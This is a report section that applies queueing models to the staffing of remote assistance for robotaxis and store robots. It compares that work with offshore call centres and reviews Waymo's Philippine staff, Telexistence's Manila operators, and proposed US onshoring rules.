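Erlang C gives no quick answer to a question such as how many more agents a centre needs if its calls double. For that, planners use an approximation:

staff = load + b × √load

The load is the number of people needed to do the work, and the second term is spare capacity for busy moments. The square root comes from the way independent requests vary. If 100 are in progress on average, the actual number typically differs from that by about 10. The value of b sets how much of this variation the centre can absorb. The Copenhagen Telephone Company was already using such rules in 1913, according to Gans and colleagues. They also give a formula for the share of callers who wait, which produces these figures:

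| b | Callers who wait | Staff for a load of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50% | 105 |
| 1 | 22% | 110 |
| 2 | 3% | 120 |
| 3 | 0.15% | 130 |

Good service is cheap for a large centre. Raising b from 1 to 3 almost eliminates waiting and takes 18% more staff.

The right value of b depends on how much waiting costs relative to an agent's time. In an example from Gans and colleagues, a centre has a load of 400, and an hour of waiting costs ten times as much as an hour of an agent's time. The best b is then about 1.68, which means 34 spare agents. If waiting cost 500 times as much, their formula would raise b only to about 2.9. Leaving a robotaxi blocking a junction does more harm than leaving a bank customer on hold, but a large fleet can allow for that with a modest number of extra supervisors.

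### Ten small centres or one large one

Suppose a company has ten regional centres, each with a load of 10. At b = 1, each centre needs 10 + √10 = 13.2 people, rounded up to 14, so the company needs 140 on duty. If all the calls go to one centre, the load is 100 and the centre needs 100 + √100 = 110 people. This saves 30 people, though about eight of them are due to rounding up at the regional centres.

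Service hardly suffers. By the exact formula, 17% of callers wait at the small centres and 24% at the large one, but waits at the large one are shorter. If calls last 200 seconds, which is about typical in the international survey, those who wait do so for an average of 50 seconds at a small centre and 20 at the large one.

Van Leeuwaarden, Mathijsen and Zwart (2017), in *Economies-of-scale in resource sharing systems*, explain why. With separate queues, an agent in one place can be idle while callers wait in another, which cannot happen with a single queue. They also compare the square-root rule with keeping a fixed number or a fixed percentage of spare staff. In the example above, a manager who kept four agents spare at the large centre, as at the small one, would hire 104 people, and nearly 60% of callers would wait. Keeping 40% spare instead would mean hiring 140, and most of the extra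 people would have little to do.

Pooling leaves agents less time to rest. They are busy 71% of the time at the small centres and 91% at the large one. In the international survey, subcontractors' centres were larger than in-house ones, and their agents took 23% more calls a day. At b = 1, the difference in size would make agents only about 4 to 7% busier, depending on how many were on duty at once, so most of the extra work must have had other causes.

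The savings also shrink as centres grow. Merging ten centres that each have a load of 10 saves 21% of the staff, while merging ten that each have a load of 100 saves only 6%. Pooling therefore helps explain why companies closed small local offices, but not why subcontractors grew to hundreds of thousands of employees.

A shared queue performs better in the model, and it can serve several buildings, as TSB's did in Glasgow and Newport. Once calls from everywhere enter one queue, the company has less reason to keep agents near particular customers and can put them where wages are low.

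### Staffing a fleet

The same rule works for machines:

load = vehicles × requests per vehicle-hour × hours per request

If 3,000 robotaxis each make one request an hour and each request takes a minute, the load is 3,000 × 1 × 1/60 = 50. At b = 1, the fleet needs 58 people on duty. The request rate is invented because developers keep theirs secret, but the result is not far from Waymo's actual staffing. Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* (2026) reports that the company has about 70 assistants on duty for more than 3,000 cars.

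There are more jobs than people on duty at any one time. Staffing one post around the clock takes 168 hours a week, which is more than four full-time jobs before counting holidays, breaks and training.

The table shows what happens as the fleet grows and its software improves. Every request takes a minute and b is 1.

| Vehicles | Requests per vehicle | Load | People on duty | Vehicles per person |
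|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | One an hour | 50 | 58 | 52 |
| 9,000 | One an hour | 150 | 163 | 55 |
| 9,000 | One every 4 hours | 37.5 | 44 | 205 |
| 100,000 | One every 4 hours | 417 | 438 | 228 |
| 100,000 | One every 100 hours | 17 | 21 | 4,762 |

If the fleet triples while requests per car fall to a quarter, the number of people needed falls from 58 to 44. Tripling the fleet without reducing requests barely changes the supervision ratio, the number of vehicles per person on duty. A car that needs a minute of help every hour takes up a sixtieth of a worker's time, so pooling alone cannot raise the ratio above 60, and going higher requires fewer or shorter requests.

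The main difference from call centres is that a robotaxi's requests come from software the developer controls. The developer can study each request and the answer that resolved it, then send every car an update that makes the request unnecessary. Call-centre work grew with the number of customers, despite menus and websites, but supervision jobs increase only if the fleet grows by a larger factor than the time spent helping each car falls. That time won't necessarily fall every year, because new cities and bad weather bring new kinds of request.

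Developers may also divide the work by difficulty. Waymo gives collisions and dealings with the police to a specialist team in the United States. If a tenth of the load in the first example went to such a team, the fleet would need 52 generalists and 8 specialists, two more people than a single pool would. A developer can therefore keep its hardest cases at home and send the rest abroad with few extra staff. Finer divisions require more staff. Gans and colleagues describe a large call centre whose agents were busy only about 80% of the time at the daily peak, probably because specialists could not take ordinary calls.

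### Goodall's estimate for the United States

Goodall used Erlang C to estimate how many remote operators the United States would need if every vehicle drove itself. He estimated from traffic data that 25.3 million vehicles were on the road at once in the busiest hour of the day shift and 17.7 million in the busiest hour of the night shift.

He had no data on how often cars would request help, so he used California's records of disengagements, the occasions when a test car left automated mode. Waymo's cars disengaged once every 17,847 kilometres in 2018, or about once every 397 hours at the average American driving speed. He assumed that each request would take one, five or ten minutes.

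Call centres often aim to answer 80% of calls within 20 seconds. Goodall set a much stricter standard, under which the chance that a car needed help and found no operator free could be no greater than the chance that a human driver became incapacitated. He estimated the latter from medical incidents among airline pilots. The choice of standard had little effect on the number of operators needed. In one case he tested, tightening it from one failure in 100 hours to one in a billion hours raised the number by only 6.3%.

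These are some of his totals, for operators working 12-hour shifts, four days on and four days off:

| Hours between requests | 1 minute per request | 10 minutes per request |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,445,392 | 14,371,422 |
| 44 (Waymo in 2017) | 34,126 | 330,628 |
| 397 (Waymo in 2018) | 4,074 | 37,538 |
| 10,000 | 220 | 1,658 |

Goodall emphasised the third row, in which between 4,074 and 37,538 operators could support all driving in the country, including private cars. Even the higher figure is less than 1% of the 4.4 million Americans who worked as drivers.

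The request rate is the weak point because test drivers take over much less often than robotaxis request help, for example with a row of cones. At one request every 397 hours, a fleet of 3,000 cars would need only four to eight people on duty, even by Goodall's strict standard. Waymo's staffing suggests that its cars need far more help than that.

His broader conclusion holds even at a much higher request rate. He calculated that 72 to 356 full-time operators could replace Uber's 3.9 million drivers, many of whom worked part time. With a one-minute request every hour, the number rises to 10,116, but those operators would still work only about 2% of the hours the drivers did.

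### Jobs moved and jobs replaced

When a company moved calls from Ohio to Manila, it needed about one agent in Manila for each one it had employed in Ohio. In the first fleet example, 3,000 cars replace 3,000 drivers on duty and need 58 supervisors. If all the supervisors are in Manila, the Philippines gains one job for every 52 driving jobs lost. After the fleet triples and requests fall, it gains one for every 205.

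At one supervisor for every 52 drivers, replacing all 4.4 million American drivers would create about 85,000 supervision jobs. Even if all of them went to the Philippines, they would equal less than a tenth of the jobs its outsourcing industry had in 2015. Cheaper rides could put more cars on the road than there were drivers, which would require more supervisors. Fleets also need people to clean and retrieve cars, but those jobs have to be local.

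The saving from moving the work abroad also shrinks as each worker supervises more cars. At Goodall's prices, offshoring saves $13.50 per hour of work, which is 26 cents per car if each worker supervises 52 cars and 7 cents if each supervises 205. Keeping 58 people on duty around the clock would still cost almost $7 million a year less abroad, so a developer would have reason to consider it. But the saving would make little difference to the price of a ride, and the developer might give it up to avoid a political dispute.

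Remote driving is closer to the old pattern than remote assistance is. *An Agent-Based Discrete Event Simulation of Teleoperated Driving in Freight Transport Operations* (Madadi, Nadi and colleagues, 2023) models Dutch lorries driven remotely for the whole journey. Operators can switch lorries only when the one they are driving is loading, unloading or parked. Avoiding delays took up to 0.6 operators per lorry, and accepting small delays reduced this to between 0.4 and 0.5. With 0.3 operators per lorry and a nine-hour working day, lorries that had to queue waited an average of 85 minutes for an operator. If the operators were abroad, roughly one job would move there for every two driving jobs lost, and offshoring would save far more per vehicle than it does for remote assistance.

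### Requests that arrive in batches

In the look-ahead design that Daw and colleagues preferred, one car's request becomes a batch of simulated scenarios for many workers. They calculated how many workers would keep the chance of everyone being busy to one in 1,000, if each scenario took a minute on average. Doubling the batch size doubles the number of workers needed, while doubling the number of requests less than doubles it. Drivers in the Los Angeles area cover 2.1 times as many miles as those around Minneapolis, but supporting all the traffic in the Los Angeles area would take only 1.8 times as many workers.

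When scenarios that need remote help arrive in batches, a small fleet may need more workers than it has cars. A fleet of 1,000 taxis needed no more workers than cars, even with batches of 500 scenarios. These results rely on disengagement records, so they probably understate how often cars would need help.

Daw and colleagues warn that treating batches as a larger number of separate requests always leads to too few staff. Suppose ten batches of 100 one-minute tasks arrive each minute on average, which keeps 1,000 people busy. If the tasks arrived separately, setting b = 1 would give about 32 spare workers. Covering the same share of the variation with batches takes about 225, by an approximation that Daw and colleagues offer as a guide. Pooling works because a busy moment for one car usually coincides with a quiet one for another, but it helps less with batches because their tasks all arrive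 together.

### When many cars need help at once

A power cut can have the same effect. On 20 December 2025, nearly a third of San Francisco lost electricity. Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes sent an assistant a request to confirm that it was safe to cross. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, and that a "concentrated spike" in these requests created a backlog.

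Waymo (2026) gave the timing in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission. Signals began to fail at about noon, but the cars had no notable trouble for some hours. At about 5 p.m. requests rose well above their usual level, and some cars stood at junctions waiting for answers. Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 p.m. Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 of its cars spent time in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. In over 96% of these stops, the car then drove on by itself. Some of the stops were due to congestion from the power cut and not to dark signals.

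Waymo's phone line for the emergency services had its own queue. City staff called it 31 times, and one of them spent 53 minutes on hold, according to The Voice of San Francisco. *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (Wang, 2026) quotes a city supervisor who described fire engines and buses stuck behind the robotaxis.

Goodall had tested his model against an emergency based on the evacuation of lower Manhattan on 11 September 2001, adding a million vehicles to the busiest hour. At night, 57% of requests had to wait, for an average of eight seconds. But he assumed that each car would need help no more often than usual, whereas in San Francisco a single cause made many cars need help more often at the same time.

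Suppose 800 of the 3,000 cars in the first example are in a blackout, and each now drives for only five minutes between requests. By a rough calculation, keeping up would take about 170 people. If the usual 58 answer requests in order, the wait eventually settles at about 20 minutes. Because pooling puts all cities in the same queue, cars elsewhere wait just as long unless the developer gives some requests priority.

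Forecasts can be wrong even without an emergency. *Capacity sizing under parameter uncertainty* finds that the square-root rule fails when uncertainty about the average number of calls outweighs random variation around it. Large pools are well protected against random variation but not against a bad forecast. At a load of 100, random variation is about 10, while a forecast that is 30% too low leaves the centre short by 30. At a load of 10,000, random variation is about 100, while the same forecast error leaves the centre short by 3,000.

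Call centres can pass calls they can't handle to a subcontractor, an arrangement that *Staffing Call Centers with Uncertain Arrival Rates and Co-sourcing* (2014) analyses. Robotaxi developers would find this harder. The subcontractor would need people who already knew the developer's software, and if it also served a rival in the same city, both fleets would need help at once during a blackout.

Waymo's main remedy was to reduce the number of requests. It had introduced the confirmations when its fleet was small, and they had worked in smaller power cuts. It can now mark an area as blacked out so that cars there send fewer requests, and an alert warns staff when requests about dark signals suddenly rise. Bilal Mahmood, the city supervisor who co-led the hearing, wanted Waymo to expand its staff and have many more people on call for emergencies. Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage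 Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) reports that Missy Cummings of George Mason University saw the failure as a reason to regulate remote assistance. A rule on maximum response times could create more jobs than ordinary demand would, but most of those workers would have little to do on a normal day.

The new software deals with one cause of surges. Waymo cars were part of the gridlock during San Francisco's Fourth of July celebrations in 2026, after which the mayor called for statewide standards for major events, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown* (2026).

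Unlike a call centre, a fleet operator can also stop demand by pausing its service. Waymo did this in San Francisco in November 2026 after floods trapped several cars (Campbell, 2026, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*). Days later, it agreed to pause again before a storm (St. Clair, 2026, *SF mayor says Waymo agrees to pause service Monday ahead of storm*). Pausing costs less than keeping 100 extra assistants for rare emergencies, but it leaves passengers without a ride when the weather is worst.

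### Attention, task switching and local knowledge

Workers need time to understand what they are looking at before they can help. Madadi and colleagues allowed remote drivers up to three minutes to take over a lorry, which had little effect on staffing because the journeys were long. This delay matters much more when requests are short. If assistants in the first fleet example needed a minute to understand each scene before giving a minute of help, the load would double to 100 and the fleet would need 110 people instead of 58.

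Supervisors also need rest. Goodall assumed 12-hour shifts, but one of his reviewers pointed out that long quiet periods and the need for vigilance might require shorter shifts and more breaks. Madadi and colleagues limited remote driving to four and a half hours before a 45-minute rest. In the first fleet example, 58 assistants would be busy 86% of the time. Limiting that to 70% would take 72 assistants and would also nearly eliminate waiting.

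Pressure to answer quickly may make the answers worse. Daw and colleagues cite an experiment with look-ahead assistance in which the best decisions often came from the workers who took longest. Erlang C does not account for this, because it treats a wrong answer as completed work. A centre that rushed its assistants to shorten the queue would look more efficient in the model even if its cars became more dangerous.

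At the hearing, Mahmood asked how Waymo could justify relying on operators in the Philippines to assess an emergency in San Francisco. Distance adds little to the wait. Waymo puts the typical one-way delay at 250 milliseconds for assistants abroad and 150 for those in the United States, a trivial difference for a request that takes a minute. Assistants are harder to pool if they need to know local roads. If 3,000 cars were spread evenly over ten cities, each with its own assistants, every city would need eight people on duty, or 80 in total instead of 58. A developer that trains everyone to cover all ten cities avoids hiring the extra 22, but has to pay for longer training or accept more mistakes.

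## Case reports from remote supervision centres now operating

Developers keep secret the request rates that queueing formulas need, but some working centres have disclosed how many people they employ. Waymo released the most detailed figures, under political pressure. Senator Markey wrote to seven American developers on 3 February 2026. At a Senate hearing the next day, Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, revealed that some of the company's assistants worked in the Philippines, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026).

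### Waymo's four centres

Waymo has about 70 assistants on duty at any time, in Arizona, Michigan and two cities in the Philippines, according to its 17 February letter to the senator. About half of its assistants work in the United States and half in the Philippines. The fleet then had just over 3,000 cars, or about 43 for each assistant on duty. The actual ratio is lower because some cars are off the road at any moment.

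Filling 70 posts around the clock takes about 290 full-time workers, of whom about 150 would be in the Philippines.

The letter's figures also put a rough upper limit on how much help the cars receive. Each week the cars complete more than 400,000 trips and drive more than 4 million miles, while 70 assistants on duty around the clock work a total of 11,760 hours. That is at most 1.8 minutes of assistants' time per trip, or about 11 seconds per mile, including time spent waiting. If each request took 30 seconds, a car could get help about once every three miles at most. Help could be more frequent, since Waymo says a typical exchange lasts "only seconds", or far rarer, if assistants spend most of their shifts waiting.

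The tasks range from checking whether a car is empty or clean to suggesting a path around an obstacle. Assistants must pass a test for each type of request before the software sends them that type. The senior team in the United States that handles crashes also has a tool that prompts a stopped car to move off a fast road at 2 miles per hour, but as of February 2026 nobody had used it outside training.

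The letter states that Waymo uses no remote drivers. In *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers*, Koopman argues that supplying a single input can be enough to make someone a driver, and that Waymo avoided the question at the hearing. The dispute is about what "driver" means, so the company's description of the tools can be accurate even if Koopman is right.

Waymo's assistants in the Philippines need a Philippine driving licence and upper-intermediate English, and they learn American road rules. They typically work nine-hour shifts. Every three months, Waymo randomly tests 45% of all its assistants for drugs and alcohol. An assistant who makes a mistake immediately loses certification and must retrain before handling live requests again. These rules are stricter than most call centres would need. Assistants also receive monthly coaching and have a sample of their past cases checked,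 practices that would be familiar to any call-centre agent.

The assistant in the school bus case, the best-known error, was in Michigan, so distance does not explain the mistake. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey asks whether the assistant lacked an American licence or saw outdated information because of a slow connection, but the connection from Michigan is faster than from the Philippines, and the mistake was a simple one that could happen in any country. One case cannot show whether assistants in the Philippines make more or fewer mistakes, and Waymo has not published error rates for either country.

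Waymo's fleet has grown since the letter, reaching 4,000 cars by October 2026, and the company plans to have 20,000 by the end of 2027 (Dimauro, *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet*, 2026). At February's ratio, 20,000 cars would need about 470 assistants on duty, or nearly 2,000 full-time workers. To manage with the original 70 on duty, Waymo would have to cut the help each car needs by about 85%. According to the letter, better software has already "materially reduced" requests per mile, but it gives no figure. Expanding to new cities makes such reductions harder. Waymo was operating in 15 American cities by August, and its cars kept meeting situations they were not prepared for (The Star, *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches*, 2026).

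### Who employs Waymo's assistants

Waymo's letter does not name the subcontractors that help oversee its Philippine staff or whoever employs the American half, but job adverts provide some clues. In May 2026 TaskUs, a call-centre subcontractor with about 60,000 employees, was recruiting a "fleet response team member" to help self-driving cars in Los Angeles, San Francisco, Phoenix and Austin. Another TaskUs advert, *Autonomous Vehicle Emergency Response Specialist*, offers similar work in Chandler, Arizona, and Novi, Michigan.

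Neither advert names the client. But "fleet response" is Waymo's term, Waymo serves all four cities, and the assistant in the school bus case worked in Novi. TaskUs therefore probably supplies some of Waymo's American assistants, though neither company's published material confirms it. If so, Waymo outsourced the work in the US as well as abroad, and its American assistants may be on a subcontractor's pay scale, though the advert leaves the salary range blank.

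According to the adverts, the general role requires two years' experience in customer service and calming people down, three years' driving, and the ability to stay "focused and seated for multiple hours". The emergency role requires at least six months' experience handling 911 calls. The subcontractor doesn't ask for a degree or technical training for either role. By contrast, CleanTechnica's *Waymo’s Remote Operations Strategy Highlights Why the Philippines is a Critical Hub* (2026) reports that staff at Waymo's Philippine contractor include people with backgrounds in automotive systems and mapping. Its sources come from the Philippine outsourcing association, which wants the country to be known for skilled work. Both descriptions could be true, since graduates are common in Philippine call centres.

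Waymo manages these suppliers much as other companies manage call-centre subcontractors. Its job advertisement *Global Service Delivery Program Lead* (2026) lists a requirement of at least five years' experience in business process outsourcing and a salary of $190,000 to $241,000. The duties include expanding suppliers' work, removing suppliers, and matching staff to demand. A developer that can replace its suppliers can move work between countries without closing an office of its own.

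### The developers that kept the work at home

The other six companies kept all their assistance for American vehicles in the United States, and appear to hire the assistants themselves. The delays are those the companies gave Markey's office:

| Developer | Location of assistants | Typical one-way delay |
|---|---|---|
| Aurora | Texas, Pennsylvania | Not disclosed |
| May Mobility | Michigan | 100–140 ms |
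| Motional | Nevada | 300 ms to the centre, 80 ms back |
| Nuro | United States | 200 ms |
| Tesla | Texas, California | Not disclosed |
| Waymo | Arizona, Michigan | 150 ms |
| Waymo | Philippines | 250 ms |
| Zoox | United States | Only the worst case, 333 ms |

Data from a Motional car takes longer to reach Las Vegas than data from a Waymo car typically takes to reach the Philippines. The companies may not have measured the same thing, but network design matters as well as distance. Markey's office is right that Waymo's overseas delay is two-thirds longer than its domestic one, but the difference is only a tenth of a second. The senator's report cites research suggesting that delays of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous, but nobody has established a limit for remote assistance.

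Six out of seven companies is 86%, which happens to match the share of call centres in the international survey that served their own country. Both figures count organisations rather than workers. May Mobility has "a relatively small number" of assistants in one office in Ann Arbor, most of them on a shift that ends at 6 p.m. If the other five teams are also small, a large share of the assistants who help American vehicles could be in the Philippines.

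Direct employment benefits the assistants. At Aurora they can receive annual bonuses and shares in the company, according to Interiano. Some once sat behind the wheel of its test vehicles and held commercial driving licences. This is one of the few documented cases of drivers moving into remote supervision, and it would be harder to repeat with a centre in another country. The work is still demanding, with 12-hour day or night shifts, three or four days a week.

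### Telexistence's robots and their operators in Manila

About 60 people in Manila look after Telexistence's shelf-stocking robots around the clock in more than 300 Tokyo convenience stores. They work for Astro Robotics, the Philippine subcontractor. The news site Rest of World reported this in October 2025. Human Progress, Outsource Accelerator and several other sites have repeated its findings, so their agreement is not independent confirmation.

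The operators earn $250 to $315 a month. RoboHorizon's *Japan's Store Robots Get Human Pilots From Afar* (2025) describes this as equivalent to call-centre pay, but it is at the bottom of the range Fortune gives for Filipino call-centre workers, about $243 to $1,948 a month. At the exchange rate of late 2025, the best-paid robot operators earned about 18,000 pesos, roughly what a typical beginner in Manila's outsourcing industry earned in 2014, and prices have risen a good deal since then. Controlling a robot through a virtual-reality headset does not seem to pay better than answering a telephone, though it may sound more skilled.

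Low wages in Manila are central to the business. Holistic News' *AI Is Taking Cashier Jobs* compares the operators' pay with a Japanese minimum wage of nearly $2,400 a month. That figure looks about double the true one, since Japan's average minimum is a little over 1,100 yen an hour, or about $1,200 for a full-time month. Even at the lower wage, a Japanese operator would cost around four times as much as one in Manila.

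At the top of the Manila pay range, 60 operators cost $18,900 a month, or $63 for each of 300 shops. That would pay a Japanese shop worker on the minimum wage for less than nine hours. Operators on the Japanese minimum wage would cost about $240 per shop a month. These figures leave out the robots, the office and Astro Robotics' profit, but the wage gap is why the operators' location matters to a company whose robots do low-paid work.

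The operation has grown slowly. NVIDIA, whose computing platform the robots use, described an initial plan to put them in 300 FamilyMart shops and then expand to other chains and the United States. More than three years after the rollout began in 2022, the robots were in a little over 300 shops, including some belonging to a second chain, Lawson. Astro Robotics employed just over 30 people in December 2023, when Manila Bulletin described the project as a pilot, so its workforce roughly doubled in two years. By comparison, General Electric's Indian centres grew to more than 12,000 people in about six years.

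### Supervision ratios

Published ratios are hard to compare because they count different things:

| Case | Machines per worker | What the figure counts |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo, 2026 | 43 | Whole fleet per assistant on duty |
| Telexistence, as reported | Up to 50 | Robots one operator can supervise |
| Telexistence, from its staffing | About 21 | Shops per operator on duty |
| Cruise, before it closed | 0.7 | Taxis per worker |

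Holistic News reports one operator for every 50 robots, which doesn't fit well with the same article's statement that the robots run without help 96% of the time. If 300 robots each need help 4% of the time, 12 operators are busy on average, but that ratio would put only six on duty.

With 60 staff each working 40 hours a week, about 14 are on duty at any time, just enough to do the work of 12. The ratio of 50 may therefore apply only to quiet hours. But other reports, including RoboHorizon, describe the 4% as the share of attempts that fail. The workload would then depend on how many items each robot moves and how long each rescue takes, and neither figure is public.

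Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, had 1.5 workers for every taxi, who stepped in every few kilometres, according to press reports summarised in *Avec les manutentionnaires de robotaxis* (Guillaud, 2026), a French article about the people who look after Waymo's cars. This figure seems to include everybody who supported the fleet, on duty or not. Waymo has about 290 full-time assistants, or only 0.1 per car, but that excludes the people who clean, charge and retrieve its cars. The difference between the two figures therefore greatly exaggerates any progress.

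No developer has published its ratio of operators to vehicles at several dates, so the trend is unknown. Waymo refused to give its ratio to Markey's office, saying competitors could learn from it. The estimate of 43 vehicles per operator for February 2026 comes from totals Waymo published, but no similar totals are available for other years.

TechSpot reports that Filipino workers oversaw most of the orders taken through Presto, which sells automated order-taking to American drive-throughs. Suppose a restaurant takes 40 one-minute orders an hour and a person has to follow 60% of them. That is 24 minutes of work an hour, so one worker could cover at most two or three restaurants. A system that needs this much human involvement is close to an ordinary offshore call centre, and most of the saving comes from lower wages abroad.

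In *A Multi-Domain Review of Challenges and Lessons Learned for Scaling AV Operations*, Rudin, Lettie and colleagues (2025) argue that a centre's ratio of staff to vehicles should change with conditions. They wrote for MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, after visiting leading centres for self-driving vehicles and studying others in fields such as health care and aviation. A manager can set the ratio by measuring how much work each task involves or by deciding what performance the whole system must achieve. Better tools can later reduce the number of staff. They want developers to treat remote assistance as critical to safety until there is evidence that it adds no danger.

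Zoox monitors how busy its assistants are and takes robotaxis out of service if necessary, according to its letter to Markey. A staff shortage can therefore limit the size of the fleet, and the ratio of robotaxis to assistants observed on a normal day partly reflects how many cars the company chose to run.

Rudin and colleagues also propose ten measures of a centre's performance, including how quickly it responds to a stopped vehicle, how often its cars get in the way of emergency crews, and how many collisions involve remote advice. With these figures, outsiders could judge whether a high ratio comes from good software or from too few staff. The companies provide almost none of them in their letters, though Motional states that remote assistance has never contributed to a crash or near miss involving its cars.

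### Workers who train their replacements

Remote supervisors produce data while they help robots. When a robot in Tokyo drops a can and an operator in Manila picks it up remotely, the recording shows both the mistake and how to correct it. The operators are also training AI systems meant to make human operators unnecessary, according to the technology news site Slashdot's summary of Rest of World's report.

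Telexistence is working with the convenience-store chain Seven-Eleven Japan to develop humanoid robots for the chain's shops. One of the partnership's three stated aims is to collect large sets of robot operation data, which Telexistence will use to train models that turn camera images and instructions into movements.

Recording demonstrations for humanoid robots could increase the number of operators for a while. Operators step in only when a stocking robot fails, but they may have to control a humanoid robot from start to finish to demonstrate a task, so each hour of demonstrations would take at least an hour of work. Telexistence has not said how many people it will need for this or where they will be, and the work would shrink once it had enough data.

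Robotaxi developers also use their assistants' answers to improve their systems. Motional told Markey's office that the routes its assistants review can become training data "intended to reduce the need for assistance over time". TaskUs' job advert lists helping to improve the technology among the duties. Doing this work well reduces the demand for assistants, though fleet growth can offset that reduction for years.

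Call-centre agents who wrote the scripts for an offshore centre were in a similar position, because the scripts let somebody else do their job. A person still had to read those scripts, though, whereas a robot that learns to retrieve cans would remove the job in Manila without creating one elsewhere. None of the reports gives a date by which the operators will no longer be needed, and the published failure rate is a single figure, so it cannot show how fast the robots are learning.

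### Location and employer compared with call centres

Waymo and Telexistence moved work abroad much earlier in their development than call-centre companies did. British Gas and Barclaycard centralised their support in 1972, decades before most offshoring. Astro Robotics was controlling robots in Japan from Manila while the project was still a pilot. There is no sign that Waymo or Telexistence first opened a captive centre, as American Express and General Electric did in India.

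Waymo's division between easy and difficult work is closer to the way companies outsourced technical support by tier. It kept its emergency team in the United States and sent simpler requests abroad. If TaskUs does supply part of the emergency team, Waymo outsourced some of the most difficult work but kept it in the country.

Cost alone would suggest using one site rather than two Philippine cities, since 150 full-time workers could easily share a building. CleanTechnica explains that sites in separate regions, Luzon and the Visayas, can cover for each other during an outage. Waymo confirms in its letter that work passes automatically to another centre if one fails. The need for backup could bring a few jobs to cities outside Manila, even in a small industry.

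As Rudin and colleagues point out, a distant centre cannot replace the local teams that recover and maintain vehicles. Waymo says in its letter that it brings hundreds of jobs to each city it serves, for mechanics, electricians, cleaners and others, and that its assistants are few by comparison. The company has an interest in stressing American jobs, and it gives no breakdown. But the claim is plausible, because hundreds of workers in each of the six cities it then served would far outnumber 290 assistants.

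### Scale and duration

The known jobs in the Philippines total only about 210 (Waymo's 150 or so full-time workers and Astro Robotics' 60), in a country where outsourcing employed more than a million people in 2015. The true total is higher, because other suppliers and clients do not publish their numbers. TaskUs' *On-Demand Travel + Transportation* mentions hiring and training more than 100 fleet response specialists, without saying where they work. It also describes a project in which 1,800 people labelled images and video for a self-driving car company. At least at this subcontractor, labelling data for the cars has provided many more jobs than helping them on the road.

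The centres are also too new to show how long the jobs last. Those that attract reporters are still open and growing, while one that closes quietly may leave no record. The clearest known failure is Cruise, whose robotaxis General Motors stopped funding in December 2024. The jobs supporting those cars disappeared without being moved abroad or automated.

Call-centre workers faced the same danger when a client failed, as when EXL's client Conseco went bankrupt. But EXL could seek other clients in almost any industry that dealt with the public. A centre that helps robotaxis has only a handful of possible clients, each with its own software.

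## Legal evidence: rules on where the work may be done

Location rules came much sooner for remote supervision than for outsourced call-centre work. American Express opened its Indian back office in 1993, and American companies had been sending calls abroad for a generation when the main federal attempt to limit the practice came in March 2026. In 2019 Florida required remote operators of driverless cars to be in the United States, more than six years before Waymo told the Senate that some of its assistants were in the Philippines.

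### Limits on foreign call centres

The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) regulates American telephone, cable and satellite companies. The FCC's *Improving Customer Service and Protecting Consumers through Onshoring* (2026) proposes these rules for their customer service:

- A company could handle only a fixed percentage of its calls abroad. The FCC suggests 30% as a possible limit.

- Agents abroad would have to tell callers where they are and transfer them to an American agent on request. The wait could be no longer than for calls that go straight to an American centre.

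- Agents abroad would have to be proficient in "American Standard English". The FCC asks whether a test should cover idioms and culture too.

- Only centres in the United States could handle passwords, social security numbers and bank details.

- No company could use a centre in a country that the government classes as a "foreign adversary". The list includes China but neither India nor the Philippines.

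Calls that involve sensitive details would not count towards the cap. If 200 of a company's 1,000 calls involve them, the 30% cap would apply to the other 800, so the company could send 240 calls abroad, or 24% of the total.

The right to transfer could also be expensive. Suppose an overseas centre has a load of 100 and a fifth of the work moves to American agents because callers ask for them. The company then needs 89 people abroad and 25 at home, instead of 110 abroad, by the square-root rule at b = 1. Its hourly bill rises 30% at the prices Goodall used, from $1,265 to $1,649, even if no caller has to explain the problem twice.

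The FCC's evidence on quality is thin. The agency quotes complaints about accents and scripts, and cites surveys in which customers rated call centres below every other part of their provider's service, but those ratings cover call centres in general. Its evidence on security is more concrete. In 2015 the agency settled a case against AT&T, whose call-centre staff in three foreign countries had looked up the information needed to unlock stolen phones and sold it. Some of the FCC's other cases concern contractors whom a provider failed to oversee, a risk that could arise just as easily when work is outsourced within the United States.

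Nasscom, the Indian technology industry's trade association, objected that the proposal unfairly targets all foreign centres, uses vague wording and would raise costs for customers, according to *India-Based Call Center Group Pushes Back Against Proposed FCC Rules* (Larkin, 2026). A columnist in the Philippine newspaper Philstar (2026) expects compliance costs to reduce the Philippines' price advantage even where the rules still allow offshoring. The FCC accepted replies to comments until 29 June, according to *FCC Releases Public Notice Revising Comment Dates for Customer Service Call Centers* (TLP, 2026). It had apparently not adopted a final rule by early December.

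The FCC has no general power over banks, shops or airlines, but the Keep Call Centers in America Act of 2025, a bipartisan Senate bill, would apply more widely. It would give callers similar rights to know where an agent is and to ask for an American one, and would restrict federal grants and guaranteed loans to companies that move call centres abroad. Companies would also have to tell callers when they are talking to AI and, on request, pass them to a person in the United States.

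Similar proposals were already causing concern in 2018, when Murlidharan warned in *US protectionism* that Indian call centres would be in trouble if Americans could choose to speak to other Americans. *CWA on Call Centers and Ohio AFL-CIO on Election Prep*, from America's Work Force Union Podcast, reports that the Communications Workers of America was still campaigning for the 2025 bill in autumn 2026 and that Texas, Louisiana and New York have passed similar laws. The bill will lapse if Congress does not pass it by early January 2027.

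AT&T is moving customer service work back to the United States without waiting for a rule to require it. In October 2026 it announced that its own US employees would handle customer service for home internet, home phone and most mobile contracts by the end of 2027, as Keith (2026) reports in *AT&T to Bring Back Customer Service Jobs to U.S. by 2027*. Many of the jobs will be full-time union posts, so AT&T is reversing outsourcing as well as offshoring. The threat of regulation may have contributed to the decision. AT&T also had other business with the FCC, including a request to override California's rules on retiring copper telephone lines. But customer complaints and the falling number of calls that need a person could have led to the same decision, and the announcement doesn't show how much each cause mattered.

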